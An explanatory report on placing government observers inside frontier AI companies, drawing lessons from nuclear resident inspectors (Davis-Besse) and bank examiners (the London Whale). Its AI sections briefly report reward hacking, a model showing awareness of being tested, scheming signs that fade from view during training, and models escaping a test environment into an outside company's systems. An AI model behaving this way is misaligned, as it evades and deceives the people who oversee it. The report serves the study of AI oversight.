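# Embedded State Observers Inside AI Companies as an Oversight Mechanism

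## What an embedded state observer is

An embedded state observer is a person who works inside a private firm for an extended period and answers to a government, not to the firm. Some observers only watch and report. Others advise, and some can refuse the firm's product or halt its work. American meat inspection is a routine, long-standing example. A slaughterhouse that sells across state lines may not operate without federal inspectors, who examine the animals before slaughter and the carcasses afterwards, and meat without their mark may not be sold. Governments have also placed people in nuclear plants, banks, arms factories and, in China, technology companies. Researchers and officials now debate whether to place observers in the companies that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

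### Five features

It is more useful to classify these arrangements by their terms than by job title, since one "inspector" can close a site and another can only write a letter. The relevant terms are who employs and pays the observer, what the observer has a right to access, whom the observer reports to, who can order work to stop, and how long the posting lasts.

Who pays the observer matters because a person who depends on the firm for the next contract has a reason to please it. But the firm can fund an observer without employing them. Bank regulators, for example, commonly hire their own staff and recover the cost through fees on the banks.

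Access rights specify which places, records, systems, meetings and people an observer may see or question without the firm's case-by-case consent. These rights can be narrower in practice than they sound. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026. When the programme began in November, one group of evaluators had to involve the company before holding substantive conversations with any staff whom OpenAI had not already approved, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A critic told NPR that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages.

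The reporting line leads to whoever receives the findings and decides what happens next. It can shift without any change in the law. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests frontier models, is officially an independent division in the US Commerce Department, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

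Stop power is the legal authority to halt an activity or refuse a product. A meat inspector can withhold the mark of inspection on the spot. Elsewhere, the agency holds this power and the observer has to call headquarters. This is slower, but the firm gains less by pressuring one individual.

Postings last from weeks to years. An observer who stays longer learns more about the firm and has more reason to like the people in it.

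### Neighbouring roles

Several other kinds of people check firms from close by. The table sets out the usual terms for each; individual cases vary.

| Role | Employer and pay | Access rights | Reporting line | Stop power | Length of posting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded state observer | Usually a government | Standing rights, from law or a licence | A government body | Observer, agency or nobody | Months to years |
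| Periodic inspector | A government | Legal right of entry during the visit | A government agency | Usually the agency | Days or weeks |
| Hired auditor | An outside firm that the company picks and pays | What the contract lists | The company's board, sometimes also a regulator | None, but can refuse to sign | The length of the audit |
| Court-appointed monitor | Usually an outside lawyer or consultant, at the company's expense | What the court order grants | The court | None, but the court can penalise | The term of the order, often years |
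| Employee who certifies for the state | The company | An insider's | Company managers, and the agency for certification work | Can withhold a certificate | As long as the job lasts |
| Private embedded evaluator | An outside organisation | What the company agrees to | The evaluator's organisation, the company and often the public | None | Weeks or months so far |

The second column shows the hired auditor's weakness. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compared auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aviation, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. In its framework, an auditor chosen by the audited firm tends to be lenient in the hope of being chosen again, while one appointed by a public body has to keep up quality to be reappointed. The paper also found that governments do more of the auditing themselves where failures could hurt many outsiders,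 where claims are costly to verify, where the evidence is sensitive and where a few firms dominate the market. At least the last two conditions apply to frontier AI. The comparison shows only what states tend to do, because the paper did not measure whether public auditing catches more problems.

The US Federal Aviation Administration authorises staff at Boeing and other manufacturers to make some certification findings on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than a visiting official could, but they are less independent because the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

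Private embedded evaluators are the easiest to confuse with state observers, because they may sit at the same desk and read the same logs. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what would make them independent. The AI company should not own or govern the evaluator's organisation, no payment should depend on the findings, and the evaluators should keep editorial control and have the same access as highly privileged employees. These conditions protect the evaluators from the company but do not make them answer to a state. Their findings would go to the company's board and the public.

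Leicht's AI policy essay *send them in* proposes permanent private evaluators inside AI labs, with "a direct line to the agencies", who would do little beyond what the government asked of them. Leicht prefers private staff partly because placing officials in the daily life of companies seems too intrusive. These evaluators would come close to being state observers despite being privately paid, so the definition here depends more on whom observers report to than on who pays them.

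### Presence and continuity

Continuous supervision means that staff assigned to one firm gather information about it all the time, not only at fixed inspections. They can do this without working on site, although people who imagine strict regulation of AI often picture an official with a desk in the building.

The European Central Bank's on-site inspectors work inside a bank only for a limited time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that the inspected bank must give them a lockable room and workstations, and that they can read the relevant systems, but they work to a scope and timetable fixed in advance and leave when the time is up. British bank regulators follow the large banks all year, but generally from their own offices, through regular returns and meetings with managers.

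Whether depth of access or length of stay matters more depends on how fast the firm changes. METR, a private organisation that tests AI models, placed one person at the AI company Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026 to probe part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Charnock and colleagues warn that findings of this kind go out of date quickly, because developers keep deploying new models internally, giving them new tools and altering the monitoring. On that reasoning, a short stay, however deep, shows only how the firm worked at the time.

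Although nearly everything in an AI company is on a computer, Charnock and colleagues favour work on the premises, on company-managed devices, mainly for security. Remote access to sensitive systems means sending credentials over the internet, and a thief who obtained them might be able to copy a model or remove its safety controls. The other, softer reason is that people on site hear things and can follow up an odd answer the same afternoon.

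### Why a state would embed anyone

The firm knows more than the state does, and written reports only partly close the gap because the firm chooses what goes into them. Even an honest firm's reports are limited, because its staff can report only what they have noticed and what someone has thought to ask about. When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they had to ask how the company had put together the datasets they were examining, and then requested a fuller set of transcripts. Charnock and colleagues concede that investigators elsewhere could have made the same requests. Being on site mostly makes such requests easier, and it lets an evaluator compare the written account with what people in the office do.

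In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for supervision by government. Supervisors would have the power to gather non-public information by reading internal documents, watching meetings and interviewing employees at any level. They could learn of a jump in capability that a developer has discovered but not announced, or see how the developer uses AI in its own research. They would also have discretion to act on what they find, without which they could only observe.

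An embedded observer still knows less than the company's employees and depends on them to identify which of its many records are worth examining. Apollo Research, a private organisation that studies whether AI models pursue hidden aims, acknowledges that developers have far more context on their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly build up.

That dependence is one source of regulatory capture, the process by which an overseer comes to serve or share the outlook of the firm it oversees. Economists first used the term for regulators who shielded established firms from competition, but it now covers any habit of putting the firm's interest ahead of the public's. Material capture works through rewards, typically the hope of a well-paid job at the firm. Cultural capture can happen without rewards, as an overseer who spends every day with clever, likeable specialists begins to find their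 view of the risks natural. Wills describes excessive deference as a weak form of capture, and thinks the danger is greatest where firms can pay far more than the public sector, as AI companies can. Long, close contact with a firm gives overseers the knowledge they lack, but it also leads to capture.

### How a frontier model comes into being

How developers make a model determines when an observer would learn something. A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on at least billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run is the computing process that sets or changes the weights, and it can last from hours to months.

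In pre-training, the first stage, a program feeds the network a huge amount of text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. After each batch, the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. The resulting network can continue almost any text and has learned a great deal about the world, but it follows instructions poorly.

Reinforcement learning then shapes what the model does with that knowledge. The model attempts tasks in a training environment, such as solving programming problems that have automatic tests. A grader, often another AI model, scores each attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

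Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, can use any of these copies. The sequence of checkpoints can matter more than the last one, because someone who received only the final copy would not see how the model's behavior changed during training. Charnock and colleagues cite an analysis of OpenAI's o3 model, which produced text expressing suspicion that it was being tested in 2% of cases early in one stretch of reinforcement learning and in over 20% later. They also cite work by Apollo Research suggesting that signs of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while pursuing some other aim, can increase during training and then no longer be visible.

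Internal deployment often begins well before release. The company's staff use the model to write code, run experiments, and train or monitor other models. Release comes last, when customers get access to the model or the developer publishes its weights. These stages overlap. Employees may be using one checkpoint while training continues on the next.

A government that tests only finished models learns nothing about them until the final round of evaluations, shortly before release. By then pre-training and reinforcement learning are over, and the company may have been using the model internally for some time. Serious incidents can happen before that point. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful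 external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the incident arose much earlier in development. If a company never intends to release a model, a test triggered by release may never happen. Leicht notes that a week after the public release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally.

American government testing has focused on finished models. Five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI) agreed to give the Commerce Department's testers access to models before release. The Next Web described the arrangement as voluntary, with no basis in statute and no power to block a release. It may carry more weight in practice, since Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had both received the government's go-ahead before wide release.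 But even a firm veto at that point would come after months of training and internal use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has outlined an alternative in which testers return at intervals across a model's life, including whenever a model still in training passes the previous best. Testing at that point requires someone outside the company to know that the model has reached it.

### December 2026

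Placing government staff inside AI companies remains mainly a proposal. The people known to be embedded in American AI companies at the start of December 2026 come from private organisations, on terms they negotiated with their hosts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four such organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will stay for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce will stay for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Anthropic's chief executive has pledged to host a team with ongoing access. On 6 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI companies had agreed to take on external safety auditors by the end of the month, and that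 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These auditors would not be state observers, because the companies would hire them. CAISSI would be an obvious place to base state observers, but it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

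## Nuclear plants: inspectors who work at the reactor site

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. These resident inspectors work every day from an office on the site, but they are government employees and report to an NRC regional office. The programme has run for almost fifty years, and investigators have studied its best-known failure in detail, so it offers some evidence of what constant presence can achieve.

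### How the programme began

GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by the audit office of Congress, describes a two-year trial that began in June 1974, in which two inspectors moved so they could cover four reactor sites. After a study in 1977, the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the use of resident inspectors, and the agency began assigning them to 20 sites. The NRC said its aim was to know more about the condition of each plant, check the company's work independently and respond faster in an emergency.

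On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. It was the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power, although the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on health, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The resident programme already existed, and the accident slowed it at first. The NRC had wanted 49 inspectors on site by the end of September 1979 but had only 40, partly because it had sent staff to deal with Three Mile Island. The programme then grew quickly. The agency planned to have 157 residents a year later, and by 1981 it had them at every operating plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

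Each US nuclear plant now has at least two resident inspectors. In December 2022 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 150 resident inspectors in all, including some at nuclear fuel factories and at reactors under construction.

### What a resident does

Section 50.70 of the federal nuclear regulations requires a plant's owner to give resident inspectors free office space. Once inspectors have passed the usual identity, security and radiation checks, the owner must also give them the same immediate access to the site as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming. A resident can therefore walk into the control room or question a mechanic without arranging it first, which the private evaluators at OpenAI could not always do.

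In the control room, residents read the operators' log and ask about anything that changed overnight. They also attend the plant's status meetings, where managers discuss broken equipment and the day's work. They watch tests and repairs, walk through equipment rooms, and read the plant's corrective action documents, its own records of problems and how it fixed them. Employees can bring safety concerns to them directly. If something goes wrong, the residents give the NRC its first assessment.

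Much of the work follows a national plan. Since April 2000 the NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced a grading system criticised as subjective and inconsistent. It includes a baseline inspection programme that every plant receives. Inspectors cannot check everything in a plant, so each procedure gives a range for the number of samples. The range for fire protection was until recently 16 to 24, and the inspector chose which ones. Inspectors choose with the help of probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how likely different combinations of failures are to damage the reactor core. Specialists from the regional office visit to cover subjects such as radiation protection and security.

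The baseline programme took 2,165 hours of inspection per site in 2000 and about 2,012 by early 2026, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a proposal from the NRC's staff to its commissioners. The 2026 figure, roughly one person's working year, is for a typical site with two reactors and includes the hours of visiting specialists.

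If a resident inspector finds a valve in the wrong position on a backup pump, the inspector tells the operators, so they can correct it, and informs managers at the NRC. If inspectors decide the problem is more than minor, they record a finding, and the NRC grades its safety significance from Green (very low) through White and Yellow to Red (the highest). A grade above Green normally brings extra inspections, and the NRC can also take enforcement action. The plant must fix minor violations too, but inspectors normally leave these out of the public inspection report.

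NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026) is a recent example of such a report. Three radiation specialists inspected the Michigan plant in February and March 2026, and NRC inspectors discussed the results with its managers on 12 August. The report, issued on 31 August, had two Green findings that involved violations but led to no formal citation. The company had 30 days to contest them, and the NRC also makes any reply public.

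NRC inspectors have not always agreed on which problems are minor and which count as findings. The number of Green findings once differed so much between regions that in 2015 the agency trained its inspectors to apply the threshold more consistently. The regions' numbers then converged, but the training happened only once, and King notes that its effect fades as new inspectors replace those who leave.

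Some evidence suggests that inspectors find more of the serious problems during routine work than during big scheduled visits. Over ten years, NRC inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure for checking how well plants identify and correct their own problems. Twelve were rated White, and none of those came from the team inspection held every two years. Twelve is a small number, but the NRC staff also concluded that inspectors are more likely to notice significant problems in their daily work and when following up particular issues.

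### Who can stop a reactor

A resident inspector cannot order a reactor to shut down, but the NRC can, as its inspector general (2002) explained in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*. The agency can modify, suspend or revoke a plant's licence if public health or safety requires it, and the company has to obey because it may not run a reactor without a licence. The commissioners have delegated authority to sign such orders to the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation at headquarters.

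Plants must also shut down without an order in some circumstances. Every licence includes technical specifications, which are written limits on how the plant may run, such as how much cooling water may leak and which safety equipment must be working. When a plant no longer meets one of these conditions, its operators typically have a set time to fix the problem and must shut the reactor down if they cannot. A resident inspector who notices a failed pump can start that period by pointing it out, without having to persuade headquarters that the plant is dangerous.

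### Money and independence

Plant owners pay for this oversight, much as banks do for theirs. Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget through fees, including an annual charge for each reactor and hourly charges for inspections. The hourly charges give owners a reason to lobby for fewer inspections.

Residents usually live near the plant, so they are likely to run into its staff outside work. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees, and they must disclose any existing relationships with plant staff or contractors. No resident may stay at one plant for more than seven years, a limit that used to be five. In NRC (1997), NRC staff thought the five-year rule had probably helped keep residents objective, but they were preparing a trial of seven years because they also wanted to keep experienced people in place.

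### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had resident inspectors while acid was eating a hole in the top of its reactor. The reactor sits in a steel vessel with a removable lid, called the head. The head is about 15 feet across and more than six inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining on the inside. Control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction, pass through the head in tubes called nozzles. The cooling water contains boric acid, which also helps control the reaction but corrodes ordinary steel. If a nozzle cracks, water can seep out and leave acid on top of the head.

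On 5 March 2002, a cracked nozzle tipped to one side while workers were repairing it. Next to it they found a cavity with an area of 20 to 30 square inches, where the acid had gone through the full thickness of the ordinary steel. Only the lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding in the cooling water, and it wasn't designed to do that. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant, which can melt the fuel.

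Nobody could examine the nozzles while the reactor was running, so the residents' best chances to learn about the head came during refuelling shutdowns, in 1996, 1998 and 2000. Between shutdowns there were indirect signs, which the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* later compiled. Boric acid kept clogging the air coolers inside the containment building, and workers cleaned them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. After workers reversed a temporary change to the pipes around a relief valve, which had seemed to explain the clogging, the coolers still needed another 11 cleanings before February 2002.

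Acid also clogged the filters in the radiation monitors. Staff normally changed these once a month, but from late 1998 they changed them every week or two, and sometimes every day. In May 1999 a reddish-brown material began to collect on the filters. A laboratory identified iron oxide (rust) and suggested that it came from a very small steam leak.

The resident inspectors knew about the leakage. They mentioned it in five consecutive inspection reports in 1999, and regional office staff often discussed it at their daily meeting over about three years. In the last report, the inspectors wrote that the source of the rust was still unknown and that the company planned a thorough search during the 2000 shutdown. The task force found no record that any NRC inspector later examined the company's efforts to find the source.

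In April 2000 the plant's staff filmed heavy deposits of acid on the head. The senior resident inspector learned of the deposits but did not tell a supervisor or follow up. At the time, someone showed a resident inspector a picture of the rust and acid, which GAO (2004) later published. Workers removed the cleaning equipment after one day, without consulting the engineer in charge of the job, and moved the head back on schedule with some of the acid still on it. The company's quality auditors, who had not looked at the head or watched the video, then praised the cleaning as thorough.

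The leak was within the limit in the technical specifications, so it did not force a shutdown. The company also had plausible explanations for it, chiefly the relief valve and some leaky joints above the head, and NRC staff did not question either one hard enough. The company's own check in 1999 had found no leaking joints. Many engineers believed that acid on the hot head would dry into harmless crystals. Some people at the NRC knew of tests showing that acid solution from a leak could eat away about four inches of steel a year, but most of their colleagues did not.

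NRC managers regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and were preoccupied with other plants in the region. Inspectors also tended to look at each symptom separately. Twice they checked the radiation protection of workers cleaning the air coolers but did not assess why the coolers needed so much cleaning.

The NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the NRC and the industry for not learning from earlier leaks, the company for neglecting safety problems, and the NRC for not connecting the information it already had. Senior managers accepted all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

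The inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, looked separately at the April 2000 shutdown. *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* (Collins, 2004) lists the findings. Both residents had reviewed a plant report describing the corrosion, but they did not recognise its significance or pass the information to regional managers. Headquarters therefore did not have this information in November 2001, when it was deciding whether Davis-Besse could keep running. Collins, writing for the NRC, agreed that its programmes needed to improve and called the case "an institutional failure on the part of the NRC."

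The November 2001 decision was about how soon Davis-Besse had to inspect its nozzles for cracks. Other plants had found cracked nozzles, and the NRC had asked the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse wanted to wait until its next planned shutdown, at the end of March. NRC headquarters drafted an order to shut the plant down, and a senior manager then called the company's president to ask what the company could offer instead. The company proposed to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then and keep its backup systems available. Three members of the NRC's staff still voted for the order. In a second vote, on a narrower question, everyone agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to blow out before 16 February, and the NRC never issued the order.

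The inspector general found that the staff had considered what an unplanned shutdown would cost the company. In NRC (2003), the agency called that inquiry "seriously inaccurate and misleading" and argued that the company's concessions had made the shutdown order unnecessary. The cracks partly supported its argument, since they turned out to be fewer and smaller than its cautious estimates. But the staff in Maryland, who had the power to stop the reactor, made the decision without knowing about the corrosion report from 2000. The resident inspectors who had read it did not realise how much it mattered.

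### Fewer inspection hours since 2025

After Davis-Besse, the NRC required inspectors to examine three to six problems at each plant in depth every year, and told resident inspectors to report on trends twice a year. More recently, it has been cutting inspections. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the agency to make its oversight more efficient, and Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. Starting in July 2025, inspectors were to complete the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of aiming for the middle of the range.

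The staff proposed much larger cuts in February 2026. The table shows the yearly hours per site in King.

| Inspection area | Before | Staff plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Problem correction, performance data and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 | −49% |
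| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

The plan kept at least two residents at every existing plant but cut their baseline work by 232 hours. Residents would take on some of the regional specialists' work, and the staff expected the number of specialists to change. The plan would end five of the residents' procedures as separate inspections, including those for flood protection and plant modifications, and move the parts most relevant to risk into other procedures. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes that the five had found few problems.

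The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March, with changes that Herrera (2026) set out in *Staff Requirements*. They kept the team inspection of how plants correct problems, which the staff had wanted to fold into other work, but made it smaller and cut it to once every three years. They also set a new 175-hour engineering inspection for every three years, not every year as the staff had proposed. That averages about 58 hours a year, compared with 280 under the old programme. Residents are to receive training for their wider duties.

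In April the commissioners voted to cut the resources for security inspections by about half, according to the NRC. After a phase-out ends in 2028, plants will run the security drills that the NRC now leads, and the agency will observe (Nuclear News, 2026, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*). A broader rewrite of the rules on reactor licensing and oversight was still a proposal in September (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The NRC's staff have left open whether the next generation of reactors will need resident inspectors.

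The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the agency's announcement that the changes "right-size our oversight program" to match the industry's high level of safety. According to NRC staff, events that could have led towards an accident fell by about 60% over 25 years, while inspection hours fell by only 7%. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have run at roughly half their rate in the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. These figures do not show how much of the improvement was due to the inspections. An NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find," and said that some of it was significant for safety. The staff's own list of drawbacks includes missing hidden faults and being slower to notice that a plant is getting worse.

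A change in what counts as a finding may matter more than the change in hours. Under the new criteria, a problem generally must have had an actual effect to count as more than minor. The staff expect this to make grading more consistent, though at least one person formally objected. If equipment has lost some of its safety margin but still works, the problem is minor, and the public is unlikely to read about it. The early signs at Davis-Besse were mostly of this kind, such as a leak below the limit and filters that needed changing too often. The plan also reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, based on inspectors' survey answers and the industry's performance.

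The staff aim to finish reviewing the new programme by December 2028, and the commissioners have said they could adjust inspections again if safety declines significantly.

### Why the job is manageable

A resident inspector can learn a plant thoroughly because its design changes little. Owners now tend to preserve the original design, which King gives as one reason for needing fewer engineering inspections. An inspector can check the equipment against its drawings. The technical specifications also state which equipment has to work and within what limits, which settles many arguments in advance. AI developers have no comparable set of standards.

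Reactors also resemble one another, and engineers have decades of records of how they fail. By November 2001, the six other operating plants from the same manufacturer as Davis-Besse had all inspected their nozzles and found cracks in them or their welds. NRC staff concluded that Davis-Besse probably had cracks too, and the 2002 inspection found them in 5 of its 69 nozzles. The corrosion of the reactor head surprised them, even though plants had been reporting acid damage for more than 30 years. An NRC engineer told the inspector general that such corrosion "was not on the radar screen."

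## Banks: examiners assigned to one institution

American regulators assign teams of examiners to the largest banks year-round because a bank's risks can change in a single day of trading, whereas a reactor's design stays roughly the same for decades. Supporters of closer oversight of AI companies often point to this arrangement. Wills traces supervision as a form of regulation back to bank oversight, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited banking as a precedent for embedding evaluators.

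### The teams

Two agencies do most of this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks, as well as some state-chartered banks. Its Board in Washington sets policy and delegates most of the daily supervision to 12 regional Reserve Banks. Both agencies supervise groups such as JPMorgan Chase.

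The OCC assigns the largest and most complex banks their own full-time examiners, according to its examiner handbook, *Large Bank Supervision* (2018). An examiner-in-charge leads each team, and the OCC rotates these leaders periodically to keep them objective. In 2012, about 65 OCC examiners and related staff worked on site at JPMorgan, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). They carried out about 60 examinations a year, each lasting three to six weeks and covering one area of the business. An ordinary national bank gets a full on-site examination every 12 to 18 months, according to the OCC's *Examinations*.

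The Federal Reserve has dedicated teams for the larger firms it supervises. Between examinations, these teams meet the bank's managers, read its internal risk reports and talk to other regulators. They also take part in "horizontal" examinations, in which examiners put the same questions to several banks at once to see whether one bank's methods are weaker than its rivals'.

Examiners spend much of their time reviewing how a bank manages its risks. They do not approve each loan or trade, and the bank's managers remain responsible for those decisions. This approach lets a few dozen people cover a company with trillions of dollars in assets, but they have to rely heavily on the bank's own controls and reports.

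Regulators disagree about whether examiners need to be based inside the bank. American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks* reports that a team of international regulators, reviewing the OCC at the request of its head, recommended moving resident examiners out of the biggest banks. The usual worry about resident examiners is cultural capture, meaning that they come to share the bank's point of view.

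### From a question to an order

Examiners usually start with a list of requests for policies, risk limits, audit reports and records of what the bank holds. The bank's staff collect these documents. The examiners then interview the people who run the business and check whether they follow their own rules.

In 2010 the OCC examined JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion in surplus deposits. The examiners found that it lacked clear records of its investment decisions and a documented method for managing some of its risks. Before putting this in writing, the lead examiner for trading held the customary closing meeting with Ina Drew, who ran the office. According to the OCC, Drew objected "sternly" for 45 minutes and complained that the regulator was trying to "destroy" the business, though she remembered the meeting as a good two-way discussion.

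The supervisory letter the OCC sent on 8 December 2010 contained a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a finding that the bank has to correct. Examiners can also make recommendations, which a bank may decline to follow. The Federal Reserve issues MRAs too, and has a more urgent version called a "matter requiring immediate attention".

Drew replied in January 2011. She promised better records for the larger of two groups of investments but did not mention the other, and the OCC did not notice the omission. OCC examiners normally check after a year whether a bank has fixed a problem. In this case they had set no deadline, and they put off the check until the autumn of 2012 because of other priorities.

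Findings also influence a bank's ratings. Regulators score each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) in the six CAMELS categories: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give it an overall score. Bankers care about these scores, which the public never sees, because a poor one can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and delay its mergers. The OCC lowered JPMorgan's management score in July 2012, citing "lax governance and oversight" in the investment office.

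If a bank still does not fix a problem, the agency can take enforcement action. This can be informal, such as a memorandum of understanding in which the bank's directors commit to specific fixes, or formal and binding, such as a cease-and-desist order. The OCC can issue a cease-and-desist order if it has reasonable cause to believe that a bank has broken the law or engaged in unsafe practices. JPMorgan consented to one on 14 January 2013, just over two years after the letter about record-keeping. By then, a portfolio in the group that Drew's reply had left out had lost at least $6.2 billion.

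The on-site examiners could not have stopped those trades on their own authority. The OCC told Senate investigators that even if it had known about the portfolio when JPMorgan created it in 2006, the agency could only have monitored the portfolio.

### What stays secret

Supervisory letters, ratings and examination reports are confidential supervisory information. They belong to the agency, and a bank may not publish its own rating without permission. Formal orders are the main exception, since the agencies normally make them public.

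This secrecy has two main purposes. Bankers are more willing to hand over unflattering documents if competitors and investors will not see them. Publishing a bad rating could also frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, and the withdrawals might destroy a bank that could otherwise have fixed its problems.

Because supervisory findings are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the examiners are doing their job, and a bank can exaggerate how much they know. On 13 April 2012, JPMorgan's chief financial officer told investors that the investment office's positions were "fully transparent to the regulators". The bank had first described them to the OCC only a few days earlier, and only in general terms. The public learned what supervisors had written about Silicon Valley Bank only after it failed, when the Federal Reserve released more than two dozen confidential documents, according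 to regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

Banks sometimes withheld information from examiners despite confidentiality rules. In early 2012, JPMorgan stopped sending the OCC its investment bank's daily profit and loss reports. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, thought the OCC was getting too much information, and the bank was worried about leaks, although the OCC had not caused them. The reports resumed within about a week.

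### The London Whale

The portfolio that lost the money held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. JPMorgan described it as protection against a credit crisis. Traders in London ran it, and their positions became so large that they moved the market, which gave the affair its name. The contracts' face value grew from about $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion by the end of March 2012.

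JPMorgan told the OCC very little about this. The portfolio was missing from every list of portfolios that the investment office gave the agency from 2007 to 2012. Managers also kept renaming and rearranging the larger groups of investments around it. Drew said they did so for business reasons. When the OCC later searched its files, the first explicit mention it found was in a routine risk report of 27 January 2012.

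The OCC did receive warnings, however. In the first half of 2011 the investment office exceeded its stress limits, which cap the estimated loss in a crisis, eight times. One breach lasted seven weeks and peaked at 50% over the limit. The bank reported the breaches and attributed them to its "synthetic credit" book. Examiners asked why they had happened but did not press the bank when it gave no details. Later that year the office made about $400 million from a bet that paid out when American Airlines went bankrupt. The OCC knew about the gain but did not ask where it came from.

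In January 2012 the office also broke its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. It then switched to a new model that roughly halved the estimate overnight. The bank reported the breach, the new model and the expected drop to the OCC in routine emails. Senate investigators found no evidence that anyone at the agency asked how the risk could have fallen so fast. The bank later discovered that the model contained calculation errors and relied on manual data entry, and it went back to the old one in May.

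On 31 January, OCC examiners held their quarterly meeting with the investment office's finance chief, John Wilmot. Wilmot said that the trading book would shrink in 2012, and the examiners took this to mean that the office would hold fewer positions. But the traders had already proposed buying more contracts to offset the ones they held. They had also told their managers about a $100 million loss, which Wilmot did not mention. He later told the investigators that he had meant only that a regulatory measure of risk would shrink, and that he had not known how the traders planned to reduce it.

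Then the OCC stopped receiving some of the regular reports. The investment office had started its own monthly management report but did not send it to the OCC from January to April. The OCC also did not receive the office's valuation reports for February and March. It did not notice that reports were missing until newspapers wrote about the trades on 6 April. When it asked for the missing valuation reports a week later, the bank sent them the same day.

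Even then, the examiners accepted the bank's reassurances and considered the matter closed by the end of April. On 4 May, executives told the OCC that the portfolio had lost about $1.6 billion, when the bank's internal reports already showed $2.3 billion. Some earlier figures were also wrong because traders had overvalued their positions. The bank eventually lowered its reported first-quarter income by $660 million before tax.

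The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed both JPMorgan and the OCC. The bank had withheld information and sometimes given incorrect answers. The OCC had received notice in early 2012 that the portfolio had breached all five types of risk limit that applied to it, and had not investigated. An internal OCC review called the portfolio "obscure but not hidden".

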